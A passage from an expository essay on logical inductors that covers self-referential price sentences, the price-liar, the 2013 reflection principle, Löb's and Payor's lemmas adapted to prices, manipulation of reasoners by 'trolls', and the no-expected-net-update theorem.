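- if P_n(φ_n) is inside the interval by more than δ_n, then P_n(ψ_n) > 1 − ε_n;
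- if P_n(φ_n) is outside the interval by at least δ_n, then P_n(ψ_n) < ε_n.

For example, if the interval runs from 0.6 to 0.8 and the margin on day n is 1/n, then on day 1,000 the theorem covers a price of 0.7 or 0.9, but not a price of 0.6004, which is within 0.001 of the boundary. The margins can shrink much faster, for instance as 2^(−n). The theorem gives no rate for the errors.

The proof replaces the sharp question "is x above y?" with a gradual one. Let Ind_δ(x > y) be 0 when x is at most y, 1 when x is more than y + δ, and (x − y)/δ in between. This function is continuous in x, and it is never positive unless x really is above y. Let w_n be the corresponding weight for "P_n(φ_n) is between a_n and b_n", which is the smaller of the weights for its two halves. Then

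w_n · (1 − truth value of ψ_n) = 0

in every world consistent with Γ. If the price is in the interval, Γ proves ψ_n, so the bracket is 0. If the price is not in the interval, w_n is 0.

Affine provability induction carries such relations over from truth values to prices, even when the coefficients depend continuously on the day's prices, so

w_n · (1 − P_n(ψ_n)) → 0.

When the price is inside the interval by more than δ_n, w_n is 1, so P_n(ψ_n) must be close to 1. The second half of the theorem uses a weight v_n that is positive only when the price is outside the interval, so v_n times the truth value of ψ_n is 0 in every consistent world, and v_n · P_n(ψ_n) → 0.

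Suppose the inconsistency price c is 0.1. The price of "Γ is inconsistent" then tends to 0.1, so the price of "today's price of 'Γ is inconsistent' is between 0.05 and 0.15" tends to 1. The inductor never becomes certain that Γ is consistent, but it becomes nearly certain that its price for "Γ is inconsistent" is close to 0.1.

Prices are easier to reason about than provability because a finite computation settles what a price is. The introspection theorem therefore covers both true and false claims about prices, whereas Γ never proves that a sentence is unprovable. Adding a provability claim brings the asymmetry back. If the price of φ_n is 0.5 every day, the price of "the price of φ_n on day n is above 0.7" tends to 0, but the price of "Γ proves that the price of φ_n on day n is above 0.7" tends to c.

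Garrabrant and colleagues also show that the difference between the inductor's day-n price of φ_n and its own expected value for that price tends to 0. This need not hold for limiting prices, as Garrabrant's example of an inductor over PA showed. Γ can compute the price on any given day, but a limiting price depends on infinitely many days.

### The price-liar

For any rational number p between 0 and 1, the diagonal lemma supplies a sequence of sentences χ_1, χ_2, χ_3, … such that

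Γ ⊢ χ_n ↔ "P_n(χ_n) < p".

Each price-liar χ_n is true exactly when a share of it costs less than p dollars on day n. If p = 0.5, a share that costs less than 50 cents that day is worth $1 and a share that costs 50 cents or more is worth nothing, so the day-n price is always wrong by at least 50 cents.

Suppose a trader could buy one share of χ_n whenever the price is below 50 cents and sell one share otherwise. It would gain at least 50 cents on every bet. If it placed one bet at a time and waited for Γ to settle each one, it would never risk more than $1, and its winnings would grow without limit. This would work against any market, so if the definition of a trader allowed this strategy, there would be no logical inductors.

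In their longer paper, Garrabrant and colleagues attribute inductors' success in avoiding the paradoxes of self-reference to the continuity rule, under which a trader that buys low and sells high must have a price at which it does neither. In their shorter paper, they write that inductors circumvent the paradoxes because inductors' beliefs are probabilistic. Probabilities alone are not enough, since the sharp trader beats every probability the market could assign.

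### From a demand curve to a price

With a single sentence, it is easy to see that such a price exists. With many sentences, the order for one may depend on the prices of all the others, and the existence proof uses Brouwer's fixed point theorem. Suppose k sentences appear in a trader's order for day n, so that a list of prices for them is a point in a k-dimensional cube. Adjust each price by the rule

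new price = old price + number of shares ordered at the old prices,

counting sales as negative and cutting the result off at 0 and 1. Adding shares to dollars makes no economic sense, as Garrabrant and colleagues more or less admit, but the rule is continuous and never leaves the cube. By Brouwer's theorem, every continuous map from a cube to itself leaves at least one point where it is. At such a point, the trader orders no shares of a sentence unless it is buying at $1 or selling at $0. No share is worth more than $1 or less than nothing, so the trader cannot profit in any world.

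For example, let p = 0.8, and suppose a trader orders 4·(0.8 − x) shares of χ_n when the price is x. It buys 1.2 shares at a price of 0.5 and sells 0.4 of a share at 0.9. The adjustment rule turns x into 3.2 − 3x, cut off at 0 and 1, and the only price it leaves unchanged is 0.8. Applying the rule repeatedly may never reach 0.8. If the price starts at 0.2, it alternates between 1 and 0.2 forever.

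Brouwer's theorem gives no method for finding the fixed point, and the fixed point may be irrational, while prices must be rational. The algorithm therefore searches lists of rational prices until it finds one at which the trader would gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n in any world. By continuity, there is always such a list near the fixed point. The trader's gains over all days then total at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar, so the trader does not exploit the market. The full algorithm applies this search to the large trader that combines all the others.

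On day 10 the tolerance is about 0.001 dollars. If the trader in the example were the only one, the algorithm could choose any price from about 0.7988 to 0.8003, and χ_10 would be true or false depending on where in this range the price fell. About four-fifths of the range lies below 0.8, because a share bought just below 0.8 gains only 20 cents, while a share sold just above 0.8 gains 80 cents, so the tolerance allows the price to be further from 0.8 on the low side. The algorithm does not choose at random from the range, but the same four-to-one proportion appears when all the traders are present.

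### Why the price converges to p

Garrabrant and colleagues call the following theorem paradox resistance: for every rational p between 0 and 1,

P_n(χ_n) → p.

The proof uses the same kind of weight as introspection. Let w_n be the gradual version of "P_n(χ_n) is below p", with margin 1/n. In every world consistent with Γ,

w_n · (1 − truth value of χ_n) = 0,

because Γ proves χ_n if the price is below p, and w_n is 0 if it is not. Hence w_n · (1 − P_n(χ_n)) → 0. Now suppose that the price were below p − ε on infinitely many days, for some ε > 0. On all but finitely many of those days w_n would be 1, while 1 − P_n(χ_n) would be greater than 1 − p. The product could not tend to 0, so this is impossible. A similar argument, with a weight for "P_n(χ_n) is above p" and the product v_n · P_n(χ_n), shows that the price cannot be above p + ε infinitely often.

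The argument also works with a margin of 2^(−n), or any other efficiently computable margin. When w_n is positive, the other factor is greater than 1 − p, so w_n must tend to 0. So for all large enough n, the price of χ_n is within 2^(−n) of p. If 100 days were enough for the market to learn the pattern, the price of χ_100 would be within 10^(−30) of p.

The price-liar also shows why a logical inductor has to be slow. Suppose a program could compute P_n(χ_n) in time polynomial in n. It could then efficiently decide which χ_n are true, so by provability induction the prices of the true ones would converge to 1 and those of the false ones to 0. This is impossible, because χ_n is true exactly when its price is below p. So no logical inductor can compute its prices in polynomial time, which is the time limit for its traders.

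### Eighty per cent of what?

Let p = 0.8 again, so that the price of χ_n on day n approaches 0.8. If the price were exactly 0.8 every day, every χ_n would be false, and a trader could profit by selling worthless shares for 80 cents. If the price were always just below 0.8, every χ_n would be true, and a trader could profit by buying shares worth $1 for about 80 cents. The price must therefore be below 0.8 on infinitely many days and at or above 0.8 on infinitely many others.

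A theorem called recurring unbiasedness applies to any efficiently computable sequence of sentences that Γ decides. It states that the average difference between price and truth value over the first n days comes arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often as n grows, and that if this average converges, it converges to 0. The proportion of true sentences among χ_1, …, χ_n therefore comes arbitrarily close to 0.8 infinitely often, though the theorem does not rule out swings away from 0.8 in between.

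Another theorem in the same paper, unbiasedness from feedback, concerns days so far apart that a bettor has time to work out whether each sentence was true before pricing the next. If each chosen day comes late enough for someone to have computed the market's price on the previous one, the proportion of true sentences among the χ_n for the chosen days does converge, to 80 per cent.

Recurring unbiasedness also applies when a bettor chooses which days to bet on. The bettor may weight the days by any efficient rule, and the weights may depend continuously on the prices. If the total weight is infinite, the weighted proportion of true sentences cannot converge to any number other than 80 per cent. The rule "choose the days when the price is below 0.8" would select only true sentences, but it is discontinuous. A continuous approximation to it, such as w_n, gives the days a finite total weight,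 because the price gets too close to 0.8 for the approximation to separate prices below 0.8 from prices above it.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to a person. A friend with a high-precision brain scanner asks how confident you are that, at 10 a.m. tomorrow, your confidence in this very claim will be below 80 per cent. Becoming sure that the claim is true would raise your confidence above 80 per cent and make it false, while becoming sure that it is false would lower your confidence and make it true. The only stable response is to keep your confidence so close to 80 per cent that you cannot tell whether the scanner will show it below that level.

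Adding provability to the price-liar χ_n changes little. Γ decides χ_n, so in every world consistent with Γ, □χ_n ("χ_n is provable") is true exactly when χ_n or the sentence "Γ is inconsistent" is true. For large n, the day-n price of □χ_n therefore lies between about 0.8 and about 0.8 + c.

### The 2013 reflection principle

The idea of giving up exact self-knowledge to escape the liar paradox came before logical induction. Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász developed it in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013). They started from Alfred Tarski's theorem that no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for its own sentences, since the diagonal lemma would then produce a sentence that is true exactly when it is not true. One standard response is to let some sentences be neither true nor false. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic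 reflection paper* (2013) quotes Christiano and his coauthors as objecting that such a language cannot express that a sentence is undefined, and that there is no limit to how many sentences end up undefined. They proposed giving the language a symbol P for a probability function instead of a truth predicate.

The function cannot know its own values exactly. Let G be equivalent to "P(G) < 0.8", and suppose that whenever P(G) = x, the function gives probability 1 to "P(G) = x". If x is below 0.8, then G follows from something with probability 1, so P(G) = 1. If x is 0.8 or more, then ¬G follows in the same way, so P(G) = 0. Both cases are contradictory. The 2013 principle asks only for knowledge of open intervals. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b,

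if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

This allows P(G) = 0.8. The function then gives probability 1 to "P(G) is between 0.799 and 0.801", and to the same claim for every narrower interval around 0.8, but it gives probability 0.8 to "P(G) < 0.8".

These probabilities are consistent with each other only because of non-standard numbers. In the worlds where P(G) is below 0.8, which together have 80 per cent of the probability, the gap between P(G) and 0.8 is positive but smaller than 1/k for every ordinary number k. No positive ordinary rational number is that small. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves in general that every coherent function satisfying the principle gives all its probability to worlds with non-standard numbers.

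A logical inductor needs only ordinary numbers. Its price for χ_n on day n is a particular rational number. Γ eventually proves which side of 0.8 that number is on, and the price of χ_n then moves to 0 or 1. The price of each χ_n is therefore close to 0.8 only for a time, whereas the probability of G stays at 0.8. The price symbol also abbreviates a program that Γ can run, while the 2013 symbol P is defined only by the principle itself.

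The existence proofs differ in a similar way. Christiano and his co-authors applied Shizuo Kakutani's generalisation of Brouwer's theorem to the space of all coherent probability functions. This proves that a suitable function exists but gives no way to approximate it. An inductor's algorithm looks for approximate fixed points one day at a time, among finitely many prices, so a brute-force search is enough. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, which came between the two, presents a result by Sam Eisenstat and the post's author. They constructed a function that satisfies the 2013 principle for its own definition and that a program can approximate by guesses it later revises. Their method, which the post describes as technical rather than fundamental, was to keep the base theory from knowing much about the function.

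The 2013 principle holds for each sentence separately, but *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows that a coherent function satisfying the principle must give probability 0 to the claim that it is coherent and satisfies a version of the principle for all sentences. Similarly, an inductor gives each finite instance of consistency a limiting price of 1 but gives Con(Γ) a limiting price below 1, although that price is still positive.

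### Answers from philosophy

Philosophers have studied the same paradox as a question about rational confidence. Most formal work avoids the paradox by applying probability only to sentences that do not mention probability. *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (2022) drops this restriction and looks for basic logical principles that still hold. It treats probability as a predicate of sentences so that the diagonal lemma applies.

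Catrin Campbell-Moore's *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* adapts Saul Kripke's construction for truth. Kripke's method starts with no truth values for sentences about truth, assigns values where the facts already determine them, and repeats this until nothing changes. The liar sentence never receives a value. In Campbell-Moore's version, a self-referential sentence may have only a range of probabilities, which can be as wide as 0 to 1. Campbell-Moore also argues that the introspection principle should be reworded to begin "if it is true that the probability of φ is above r", using a truth predicate to move between a sentence and its name.

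*Self-Referential Probability and Rationality* (Bowen, 2021) argues that a rational agent should suspend judgement about the price-liar. This has some appeal, because an agent's confidence in the sentence is evidence about whether it is true, and every level of confidence is evidence against itself. A market cannot suspend judgement, since it must quote a price for every sentence on every day. But a price of almost exactly 0.8 is more informative than suspended judgement, because it gives the rate at which such sentences turn out to be true and changes when p changes.

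### Evasion or solution?

One could object that the inductor evades the paradox. The price of χ_n on day n is either below 0.8 or not, and the inductor never determines which in time. It avoids exploitation only because the definition excludes the one bettor who would always win.

No reasoner could do better at the first of these tasks. A price below p for χ_n is wrong by more than 1 − p, and any other price is wrong by at least p. The error in pricing χ_n on day n therefore comes from the sentence itself, not from the blurring.

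The inductor has a larger average error than a reasoner who gives every χ_n a probability of 0.79, and this comparison is harder to dismiss. That reasoner makes every χ_n true and is off by 0.21 each time. The inductor is off by about 0.2 when χ_n is true and about 0.8 when it is false, so if 80 per cent are true, its average error is 0.32. However, the other reasoner keeps selling for 79 cents a share that always pays $1, and has to ignore a perfect record of true sentences to do so. The logical induction criterion requires fair odds, even though a price that gives unfair odds would produce smaller errors here.

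Campbell-Moore (2016), in *Self-Referential Probability*, discusses both standards for a sentence that is true when its own probability is at most 1/2. On accuracy, she suggests that an agent should judge possible levels of confidence from the standpoint of its current one, instead of asking how accurate each would be if adopted. The inductor's answer passes this test, because for someone 80 per cent confident in χ_n, the probability with the smallest expected squared error is 0.8. On betting, she suggests that in this case an agent should not bet in line with its confidence at all.

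Her suggestion about betting identifies a real limit on what the inductor achieves. Someone who waits until the market has fixed its price for χ_n, and reads that price exactly, can make at least 20 cents a share by trading at it. The criterion protects only against traders who commit to an order before the price exists and whose order does not jump when the price shifts very slightly. Garrabrant and colleagues describe this as access to prices with finite precision. Finite precision is also a reasonable description of any physical measurement, including the brain scanner's, so the restriction is less arbitrary than it looks. They also mention an alternative in which traders see only truth values sampled with the prices as probabilities.

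The best reason to call this a solution is that it places no restriction on the language. Many treatments of the liar fail because their own terms can be used to build a new paradox. If liars are classed as neither true nor false, for example, the sentence "this sentence is either false or neither true nor false" creates a new paradox, and the usual defence is to make that sentence impossible to express. Γ can express everything about the market's prices, including the sharp comparison with 0.8 that no trader may use. The existence proof does not depend on what the sentences mean, so no new sentence about prices can leave the market without prices that satisfy the criterion.

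## Löb's argument with prices in place of proofs

Löb's argument limits any notion that satisfies the three derivability conditions. The market's closest counterpart to a proof of φ is a high price on φ. If high prices satisfied the conditions, an inductor would have the same limit as Γ and could trust its high prices only on sentences that Γ already proves.

Choose a rational number p between 0 and 1, such as 0.9, and write B_nφ for the sentence "P_n(φ) > p". With B_n in place of □, Löb's theorem becomes

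if Γ ⊢ B_nφ → φ, then Γ ⊢ φ.

The sentence 0 = 1 is a counterexample to this. Its price tends to 0, so from some day onwards it is below 0.9. On any such day n, Γ can prove what the market program outputs and so refute B_n(0 = 1). Γ then proves "if B_n(0 = 1), then 0 = 1", because a conditional with a false antecedent is true. In general, Γ decides every sentence B_nφ, so it proves B_nφ → φ exactly when φ is a theorem or its price on day n is at most p.

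As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Löb also showed that PA proves □(□φ → φ) → □φ for every φ. The converse is easy to prove in PA, so PA proves that φ is provable exactly when its reflection instance, □φ → φ, is provable. *Comparing Payor and Löb* explains intuitively why probabilities cannot work like this. Someone can be very sure that their opinion of x is accurate while thinking x very unlikely.

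An inductor's prices fit this description. For any efficiently computable sequence φ_n, the day-n price of B_nφ_n → φ_n is at least p minus an amount that tends to 0. If the price of φ_n is clearly below p, then by the introspection theorem the price of B_nφ_n is near 0, so the price of the conditional is near 1. Otherwise the price of φ_n is at least about p, and so is the price of the conditional, because φ_n implies the conditional. Garrabrant and colleagues do not state this result, but it follows from their theorems.

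### Where the proof breaks

The price version of D1 is "if Γ ⊢ φ, then Γ ⊢ B_nφ". It holds for each theorem from some day onwards, because the theorem's price tends to 1, but no program can compute that day from the theorem. On a fixed day, D1 can fail, which breaks lines 2 and 8 of Löb's proof. But for an efficiently computable sequence of theorems φ_n, provability induction makes B_nφ_n true for all large n, so the failure of D1 does not explain much.

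Using limiting prices would not help. Garrabrant's example showed that PA cannot always prove even that the limiting price of a trivial truth is above 0.9.

D2 can fail for prices, because it would require ψ to have a price above p whenever φ and φ → ψ both do. Suppose that φ and ψ are both true with probability 0.8, only φ is true with probability 0.1, and neither is true with probability 0.1. Then φ and φ → ψ each have probability 0.9, but ψ has only 0.8. This is the lowest probability ψ can have, because ψ is false only if one of the two premises is false, and each is false with probability 0.1. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma* gives the general bound. If both premises have probability above p, ψ is guaranteed only a probability above 2p − 1. Daily prices obey this bound up to an error that tends to 0. The failure of D2 affects line 3, where Löb combines □L → φ with □L. But if one premise is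 nearly certain, the conclusion is at least about as probable as the other premise, so line 3 could still work if B_nL had a price close to 1.

The argument depends on D3, which becomes "if B_nφ, then B_n(B_nφ)". If the price of φ_n is above p by a clear margin, introspection gives more than D3 requires, since the price of B_nφ_n is then close to 1. If the price is within that margin, introspection gives no guarantee, and line 4 can fail.

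One can try to carry the margin through the proof, but the proof still fails at line 7. Let L_n be equivalent to B_nL_n → φ_n, and take a margin of 0.01. For large n, lines 1 to 5 then show that if the price of L_n is above p + 0.01, the price of φ_n is above p. In that case φ_n is true, because we assumed that Γ proves B_nφ_n → φ_n. But line 7 needs φ_n to be true whenever the price of L_n is above p, and the argument doesn't show this for prices between p and p + 0.01. A smaller margin narrows this gap but doesn't close it.

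*Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* (2014) describes a similar breakdown in the 2013 logic of Christiano et al. It uses a sentence L equivalent to "if L has positive probability, then θ has probability 1". Following Löb's steps, the essay shows that this conditional is true of the probability function, which looks like a derivation of L. Yet if θ has probability below 1, L must have probability 0.

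L's condition amounts to "L has probability 0 or θ has probability 1". The function cannot be certain that this condition holds, because the condition specifies exact values and the 2013 principle makes the function certain only of strict inequalities. Replacing the exact values with strict inequalities loses only a little precision, but the essay found that even this small loss makes Löb's argument fail.

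### A Löb sentence for a falsehood

The breakdown is easiest to see with a sentence for which Löb's argument would prove a contradiction. The analysis that follows is an inference from the theorems of Garrabrant and colleagues, who do not discuss this sentence. Let λ_n satisfy

Γ ⊢ λ_n ↔ (B_nλ_n → 0 = 1).

Since 0 = 1 is false, the right-hand side is equivalent to "the price of λ_n on day n is at most p". So λ_n is a price-liar, except that it is also true when the price is exactly p. The proof of paradox resistance doesn't use that case, so the price of λ_n still tends to p.

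Let p = 0.9. As with the price-liar, the market cannot always err on the same side, so the price of λ_n is above 0.9 on infinitely many days. On those days B_nλ_n, which says that the price is above 0.9, is true. But B_nλ_n is provably equivalent to the negation of λ_n, so the price of B_nλ_n is about 0.1, while the price of λ_n is slightly above 0.9. Line 4 of Löb's proof is false on all but finitely many of these days, and no contradiction follows.

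With p = 0.3, the argument fails at a different step. B_nλ_n costs about 70 cents, well above the threshold, so line 4 holds. But by line 3, the proof has to derive a price above 30 cents for 0 = 1 from a price of 30 cents for "if B_nλ_n, then 0 = 1" and 70 cents for B_nλ_n. The bound on combined prices only guarantees that 0 = 1 costs at least 0.3 + 0.7 − 1 = 0, and its actual price is close to 0.

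### The price truth-teller

Let τ_n be a price truth-teller, with

Γ ⊢ τ_n ↔ B_nτ_n.

One half of this equivalence is B_nτ_n → τ_n, the hypothesis in the price version of Löb's theorem. The Henkin sentence satisfies the hypothesis of Löb's original theorem, so it is provable and its price tends to 1, but no similar conclusion follows for τ_n.

The argument behind introspection still narrows the possibilities. On days when the price of τ_n is above p by a fixed margin, the price of B_nτ_n tends to 1, and so does the price of τ_n, because the two sentences are provably equivalent. On days when the price of τ_n is below p by a fixed margin, both prices tend to 0. The only possible limit points are therefore 0, p and 1. The argument doesn't rule out several limit points, with the price near 0 on some days and near 1 on others. *Meditations* reached the same three values for truth-tellers in the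 2013 logic. Its author had hoped that a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem would decide between them, but the attempt to prove one failed in the way described above.

All three values make sense as prices. If τ_n costs almost nothing every day, every τ_n is false, and if it costs almost a dollar every day, every τ_n is true, so the market is right in both cases. A price that tends to p must fall on both sides of p infinitely often, as the price-liar's does.

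Garrabrant and colleagues do not discuss truth-tellers, and their theorems do not seem to settle which value a given inductor reaches. A simplified market suggests that this depends on how the algorithm searches for prices. Let p = 0.8, and suppose that the only trader orders 4·(x − 0.8) shares of τ_n at price x. The adjustment rule from the existence proof changes x to 5x − 3.2, cut off at 0 and 1. Only the prices 0, 0.8 and 1 stay unchanged. A price of 0.81 rises to 1 in two steps, and a price of 0.79 falls to 0 in three. Instead of following these steps, the inductor's algorithm tries lists of prices in some order and accepts the first that is good enough. With this trader alone, the search order would therefore determine whether the truth-tellers were true.

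Once Γ has proved which side of 0.8 the day-n price was on, the price of τ_n goes to 0 or 1, as it does for any other decided sentence. But in this case the market's own day-n price determined which way Γ decides the sentence.

### Payor's lemma

A lemma due to James Payor reaches a conclusion like Löb's by a shorter route:

if Γ ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then Γ ⊢ x.

In *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, x is "everyone in the group cooperates" and □x → x means that the group is trustworthy, in the sense that it cooperates if it verifies that it will. The lemma's hypothesis is that the group cooperates if it verifies that it is trustworthy. The proof takes six lines, where y stands for □x → x.

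1. Γ ⊢ x → y, because x implies any conditional that ends in x.
2. Γ ⊢ □x → □y, from line 1 by D1 and D2.
3. Γ ⊢ □y → x, by assumption.
4. Γ ⊢ □x → x, from lines 2 and 3. This is y.
5. Γ ⊢ □y, from line 4 by D1.
6. Γ ⊢ x, from lines 3 and 5.

The proof uses neither D3 nor a self-referential sentence of its own. It uses D2 only in line 2, where the conditional x → y is a theorem. The probability of y is therefore no lower than that of x, so the proof avoids the loss that weakens line 3 of Löb's proof.

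In *Probabilistic Payor Lemma*, Demski turns this observation into a theorem. Let Bx mean that x has probability above a fixed threshold c between 0 and 1. Demski assumes that if the system proves x, it also proves that x has probability 1, and that if it proves x → y, it also proves that y is at least as probable as x. The six lines then remain valid with B in place of □, so a system that proves B(Bx → x) → x also proves x.

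The proof is correct, but its assumptions concern what the system can prove about its own probabilities. Demski was unsure whether a sensible probability function could satisfy these assumptions. They hold trivially if every sentence has probability 1. They also hold if provable sentences have probability 1 and all others have probability 0, in which case B is □. Demski left open whether one can consistently add the other usual laws of probability.

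Kumar (2023) argued in *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* that the 2013 logic meets the proof's requirements. The argument assumes that a sentence has probability 1 exactly when the theory proves it, which Demski disputed in a comment. A counterexample is a sentence equivalent to "this sentence has a probability below 1". If its probability were below 1, the function would assign probability 1 to that fact, and therefore to the sentence itself. So its probability is 1, although the sentence is then false and the theory does not prove it. Kumar later added a note that the post's framing was somewhat confused and that readers should not take it literally. The lemma still holds under Demski's assumptions, but Kumar's argument does not show that the 2013 logic satisfies them.

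A logical inductor's daily prices satisfy an approximate version of the lemma, although they do not meet the assumptions exactly either. This too is an inference from the theorems of Garrabrant and colleagues. Let x_n be an efficiently computable sequence, let y_n be B_nx_n → x_n, and suppose that Γ proves B_ny_n → x_n for every n.

- Suppose x_n costs less than p by a fixed margin on infinitely many days. On those days B_nx_n is false, so y_n is true and its price tends to 1. B_ny_n then holds by a clear margin, so the price of x_n also tends to 1, which is a contradiction.
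- Suppose x_n costs more than p by a fixed margin on infinitely many days. Since x_n implies y_n, the price of y_n is also clearly above p for large n, and the price of x_n again tends to 1 on those days.

The only possible limit points are therefore p and 1. Payor's hypothesis rules out the value 0, which Löb's hypothesis allows for the truth-teller. The value p remains possible because, when the prices of x_n and y_n are both almost exactly p, they may lie on opposite sides of it.

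### Misleading a reasoner with true theorems

So far the danger has come from sentences about the reasoner's own probabilities. Demski's *All Mathematicians are Trollable* describes a danger that arises when somebody else chooses which proofs the reasoner sees. Imagine a mathematician whose probabilities are computable, respect the propositional connectives, and never assign 0 to a theorem of PA. When the mathematician sees a proof of a theorem, they condition on the theorem, as is standard in probability theory. A "troll" who shows only correct proofs, but chooses which ones to show, can then push the probability of any undecided sentence x as low or as high as they like.

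The simplest version of the argument, which Demski credits mainly to Garrabrant, starts from the fact that no program can separate the theorems of PA from the refutable sentences, even if it may give any answer for the independent ones. If every theorem had a probability above 1/2 given x, then every refutable sentence would have a probability below 1/2 given x, and a program could separate the two by computing these probabilities. So there is a theorem t whose probability given x is at most 1/2.

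The troll shows the mathematician a proof of x → t, which is a theorem because t is a theorem. Conditioning on x → t eliminates the possibilities in which x is true and t is false, which make up at least half the probability of x. All the possibilities in which x is false remain, so the odds on x fall by at least half. The troll then finds a new t for the revised probabilities and repeats the trick. If x starts at 50 per cent, ten such theorems reduce it to less than 0.1 per cent. To raise x, the troll does the same to ¬x. It can alternate forever if x is independent, or until someone proves or disproves x if it is not.

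Human mathematicians may reason in a similar way. Demski's example is the Banach–Tarski theorem, by which the axiom of choice implies that a ball can be cut into finitely many pieces and reassembled into two balls of the original size. Learning this may reduce one's confidence in the axiom. This reaction is sensible, but a troll with an endless supply of surprising consequences can exploit it.

Löb's theorem matters less here than one might expect. Demski studied a reasoner that conditions on □t ("t is provable") instead of on t, and is certain of every reflection instance □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, PA does not prove most of these instances. The reasoner avoids a contradiction because it accepts them as true without also believing that PA proves them. Demski had hoped that such a reasoner would approve in advance of how it would later respond to proofs.

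The troll can halve the odds this reasoner gives to "x is not refutable" by showing that some well-chosen x → t is provable. The reasoner is certain of the reflection instance for ¬x, "if x is refutable, then x is false", so it is also certain that x implies "x is not refutable", and its probability for x must fall too. But the simpler argument doesn't use provability claims, so giving up reflection would not protect a reasoner that still conditions on theorems.

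Someone at MIRI suggested that the mathematician should account for the troll's selection, as one would for a person who chose which coloured balls to show from a pit. Demski's follow-up, *You Can't Beat a Troll by Predicting It*, argues that this is not enough, and that a troll can succeed even if it lacks the computing power to find theorems that halve the odds. In *Questioning GLS-Coherence*, Demski called the assumptions about the original reasoner "highly questionable".

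### Two ways to resist a troll

*An Untrollable Mathematician* presents Sam Eisenstat's construction of a reasoner that still conditions on what it learns but whose probabilities cannot be manipulated without limit. The construction starts with a probability distribution μ that gives every sentence a positive chance of selection. An imaginary source announces sentences one after another, drawing each from μ and redrawing if the result contradicts earlier announcements by propositional logic. The probability of φ is the chance that φ appears somewhere in the infinite list.

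When the reasoner sees a proof of φ on step n, it conditions on "the nth announcement is φ" and not merely on φ, so the order of the proofs is part of its evidence. As long as the announcements have not settled x, the next one has a chance of at least μ(x) of being x and at least μ(¬x) of being ¬x. The probability of x therefore stays between μ(x) and 1 − μ(¬x), whatever the troll has shown. The halving trick cannot continue indefinitely, because announcing x → t does not remove the chance that x comes next.

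Eisenstat's probabilities also converge, and the limit depends only on which sentences the source eventually outputs, not on their order. If the source outputs every theorem of PA, the limit is a coherent distribution over the complete extensions of PA. A computer can calculate the probabilities at each step to any desired accuracy.

The protection is weak for most sentences. A comment on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* points out that the values of μ add up to 1, so only finitely many can exceed any given positive size. For example, at most 100 can be 0.01 or more. For sentences with smaller values, the bounds do not prevent swings between 1 and 99 per cent, although convergence means the swings in any one sentence must eventually stop.

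A logical inductor does not condition on the theorems it receives. The troll cannot drive its price for x up and down forever, because a trader could exploit the swings, so the price converges whatever the order of the proofs. The price converges even if the troll is a program that reads each day's prices before choosing the next theorems, because the market algorithm uses only the theorems revealed so far and works for every computable deductive process.

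The troll can still cause any finite number of swings, and the criterion does not guarantee that an independent sentence has the same limiting price for every order of proofs. Eisenstat's reasoner does better in this respect, but the inductor has an advantage on sentences that Γ will eventually prove. Demski worried that a troll could make a reasoner arbitrarily wrong about such sentences until their proofs arrived. For efficiently computable sequences of theorems, provability induction rules this out in the long run, however long the troll holds back the proofs.

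Demski saw a drawback in abandoning conditioning. A reasoner expects, by its current probabilities, to do well by conditioning on whatever it learns. If it will revise its probabilities in some other way, it may prefer to rewrite itself first. A logical inductor does revise them in another way, so the objection applies to it unless its current prices already match the prices it expects to have later.

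## Trust in later beliefs, and agents that act on it

Demski objects that a reasoner that does not condition may prefer to rewrite itself. This objection fails for a logical inductor if its current prices match the prices it expects to set later.

### Today's price and the expected later price

To compare the two, we need an exact definition of expected value. Let X be a quantity between 0 and 1 that some formula defines, where Γ proves that exactly one number satisfies the formula. X could be the output of a program, or the price of φ on a later day. Garrabrant and colleagues define its expected value on day n as

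E_n(X) = (1/n)·[P_n("X > 0") + P_n("X > 1/n") + … + P_n("X > (n−1)/n")].

Suppose that on day 4 the four prices in the bracket are 1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. Then the expected value is 2.4/4 = 0.6. The definition above always gives a number between 0 and 1. A more natural definition would divide the range into intervals and weight each interval by the price of "X lies in this interval", but the total could exceed 1 because several intervals may have high prices at once in a young market. If X is 1 when φ_n is true and 0 when it is false, its expected value on day n differs from the price of φ_n by an amount that tends to 0.

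A deferral function f picks out the later day. It must satisfy f(n) > n, and a program must be able to compute f(n) in time polynomial in f(n). Both n + 1 and 2^n qualify. The time condition allows a trader to work out, on day f(n), that a bet from day n has come due. The theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues call "no expected net update" then states that, for every deferral function f and every efficiently computable sequence φ_n,

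P_n(φ_n) − E_n("P_{f(n)}(φ_n)") → 0.

An arbitrage argument shows why. Suppose that on infinitely many days φ_n costs 40 cents while its expected price on day f(n) is 50 cents. A trader buys a share of φ_n for 40 cents and sells, for 50 cents, a bundle of shares that will pay whatever φ_n costs on day f(n). On day f(n) the trader sells its share of φ_n to cover what it owes on the bundle, and keeps 10 cents whether or not φ_n is true. If it waits for the deductive process to settle each deal before starting the next, its possible losses stay bounded while its gains grow without limit.

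A logical inductor therefore cannot keep assigning sentences a probability of 0.4 while expecting to assign them 0.5 tomorrow. Reasoners who update by conditioning on evidence follow the same rule, since their current probability is the average of the probabilities they might have after seeing the evidence. The inductor follows it in the long run, although it does not update by conditioning.

The theorem applies to prices on later days but not to limiting prices. In Garrabrant's example of an inductor over PA, the expected price of a trivial truth on day f(n) tends to 1, but the expected value of its limiting price tends to 1 − c.

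### Why a correct average is not enough

Suppose that today's price of φ_n is 0.5, and that the later price will be either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal probability. The later price averages 0.5, the same as today's price. But this would also be true if the later price depended on a coin toss unrelated to φ_n, and then nobody should rely on the later price. To rule this out, we have to ask how often φ_n is true when its later price is high.

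Garrabrant and colleagues generalise their theorem by multiplying both sides by a weight. Let w_{f(n)} be a number between 0 and 1 that depends continuously on the prices up to day f(n). For any efficiently computable sequence of quantities X_n between 0 and 1,

E_n("X_n · w_{f(n)}") − E_n("E_{f(n)}(X_n) · w_{f(n)}") → 0.

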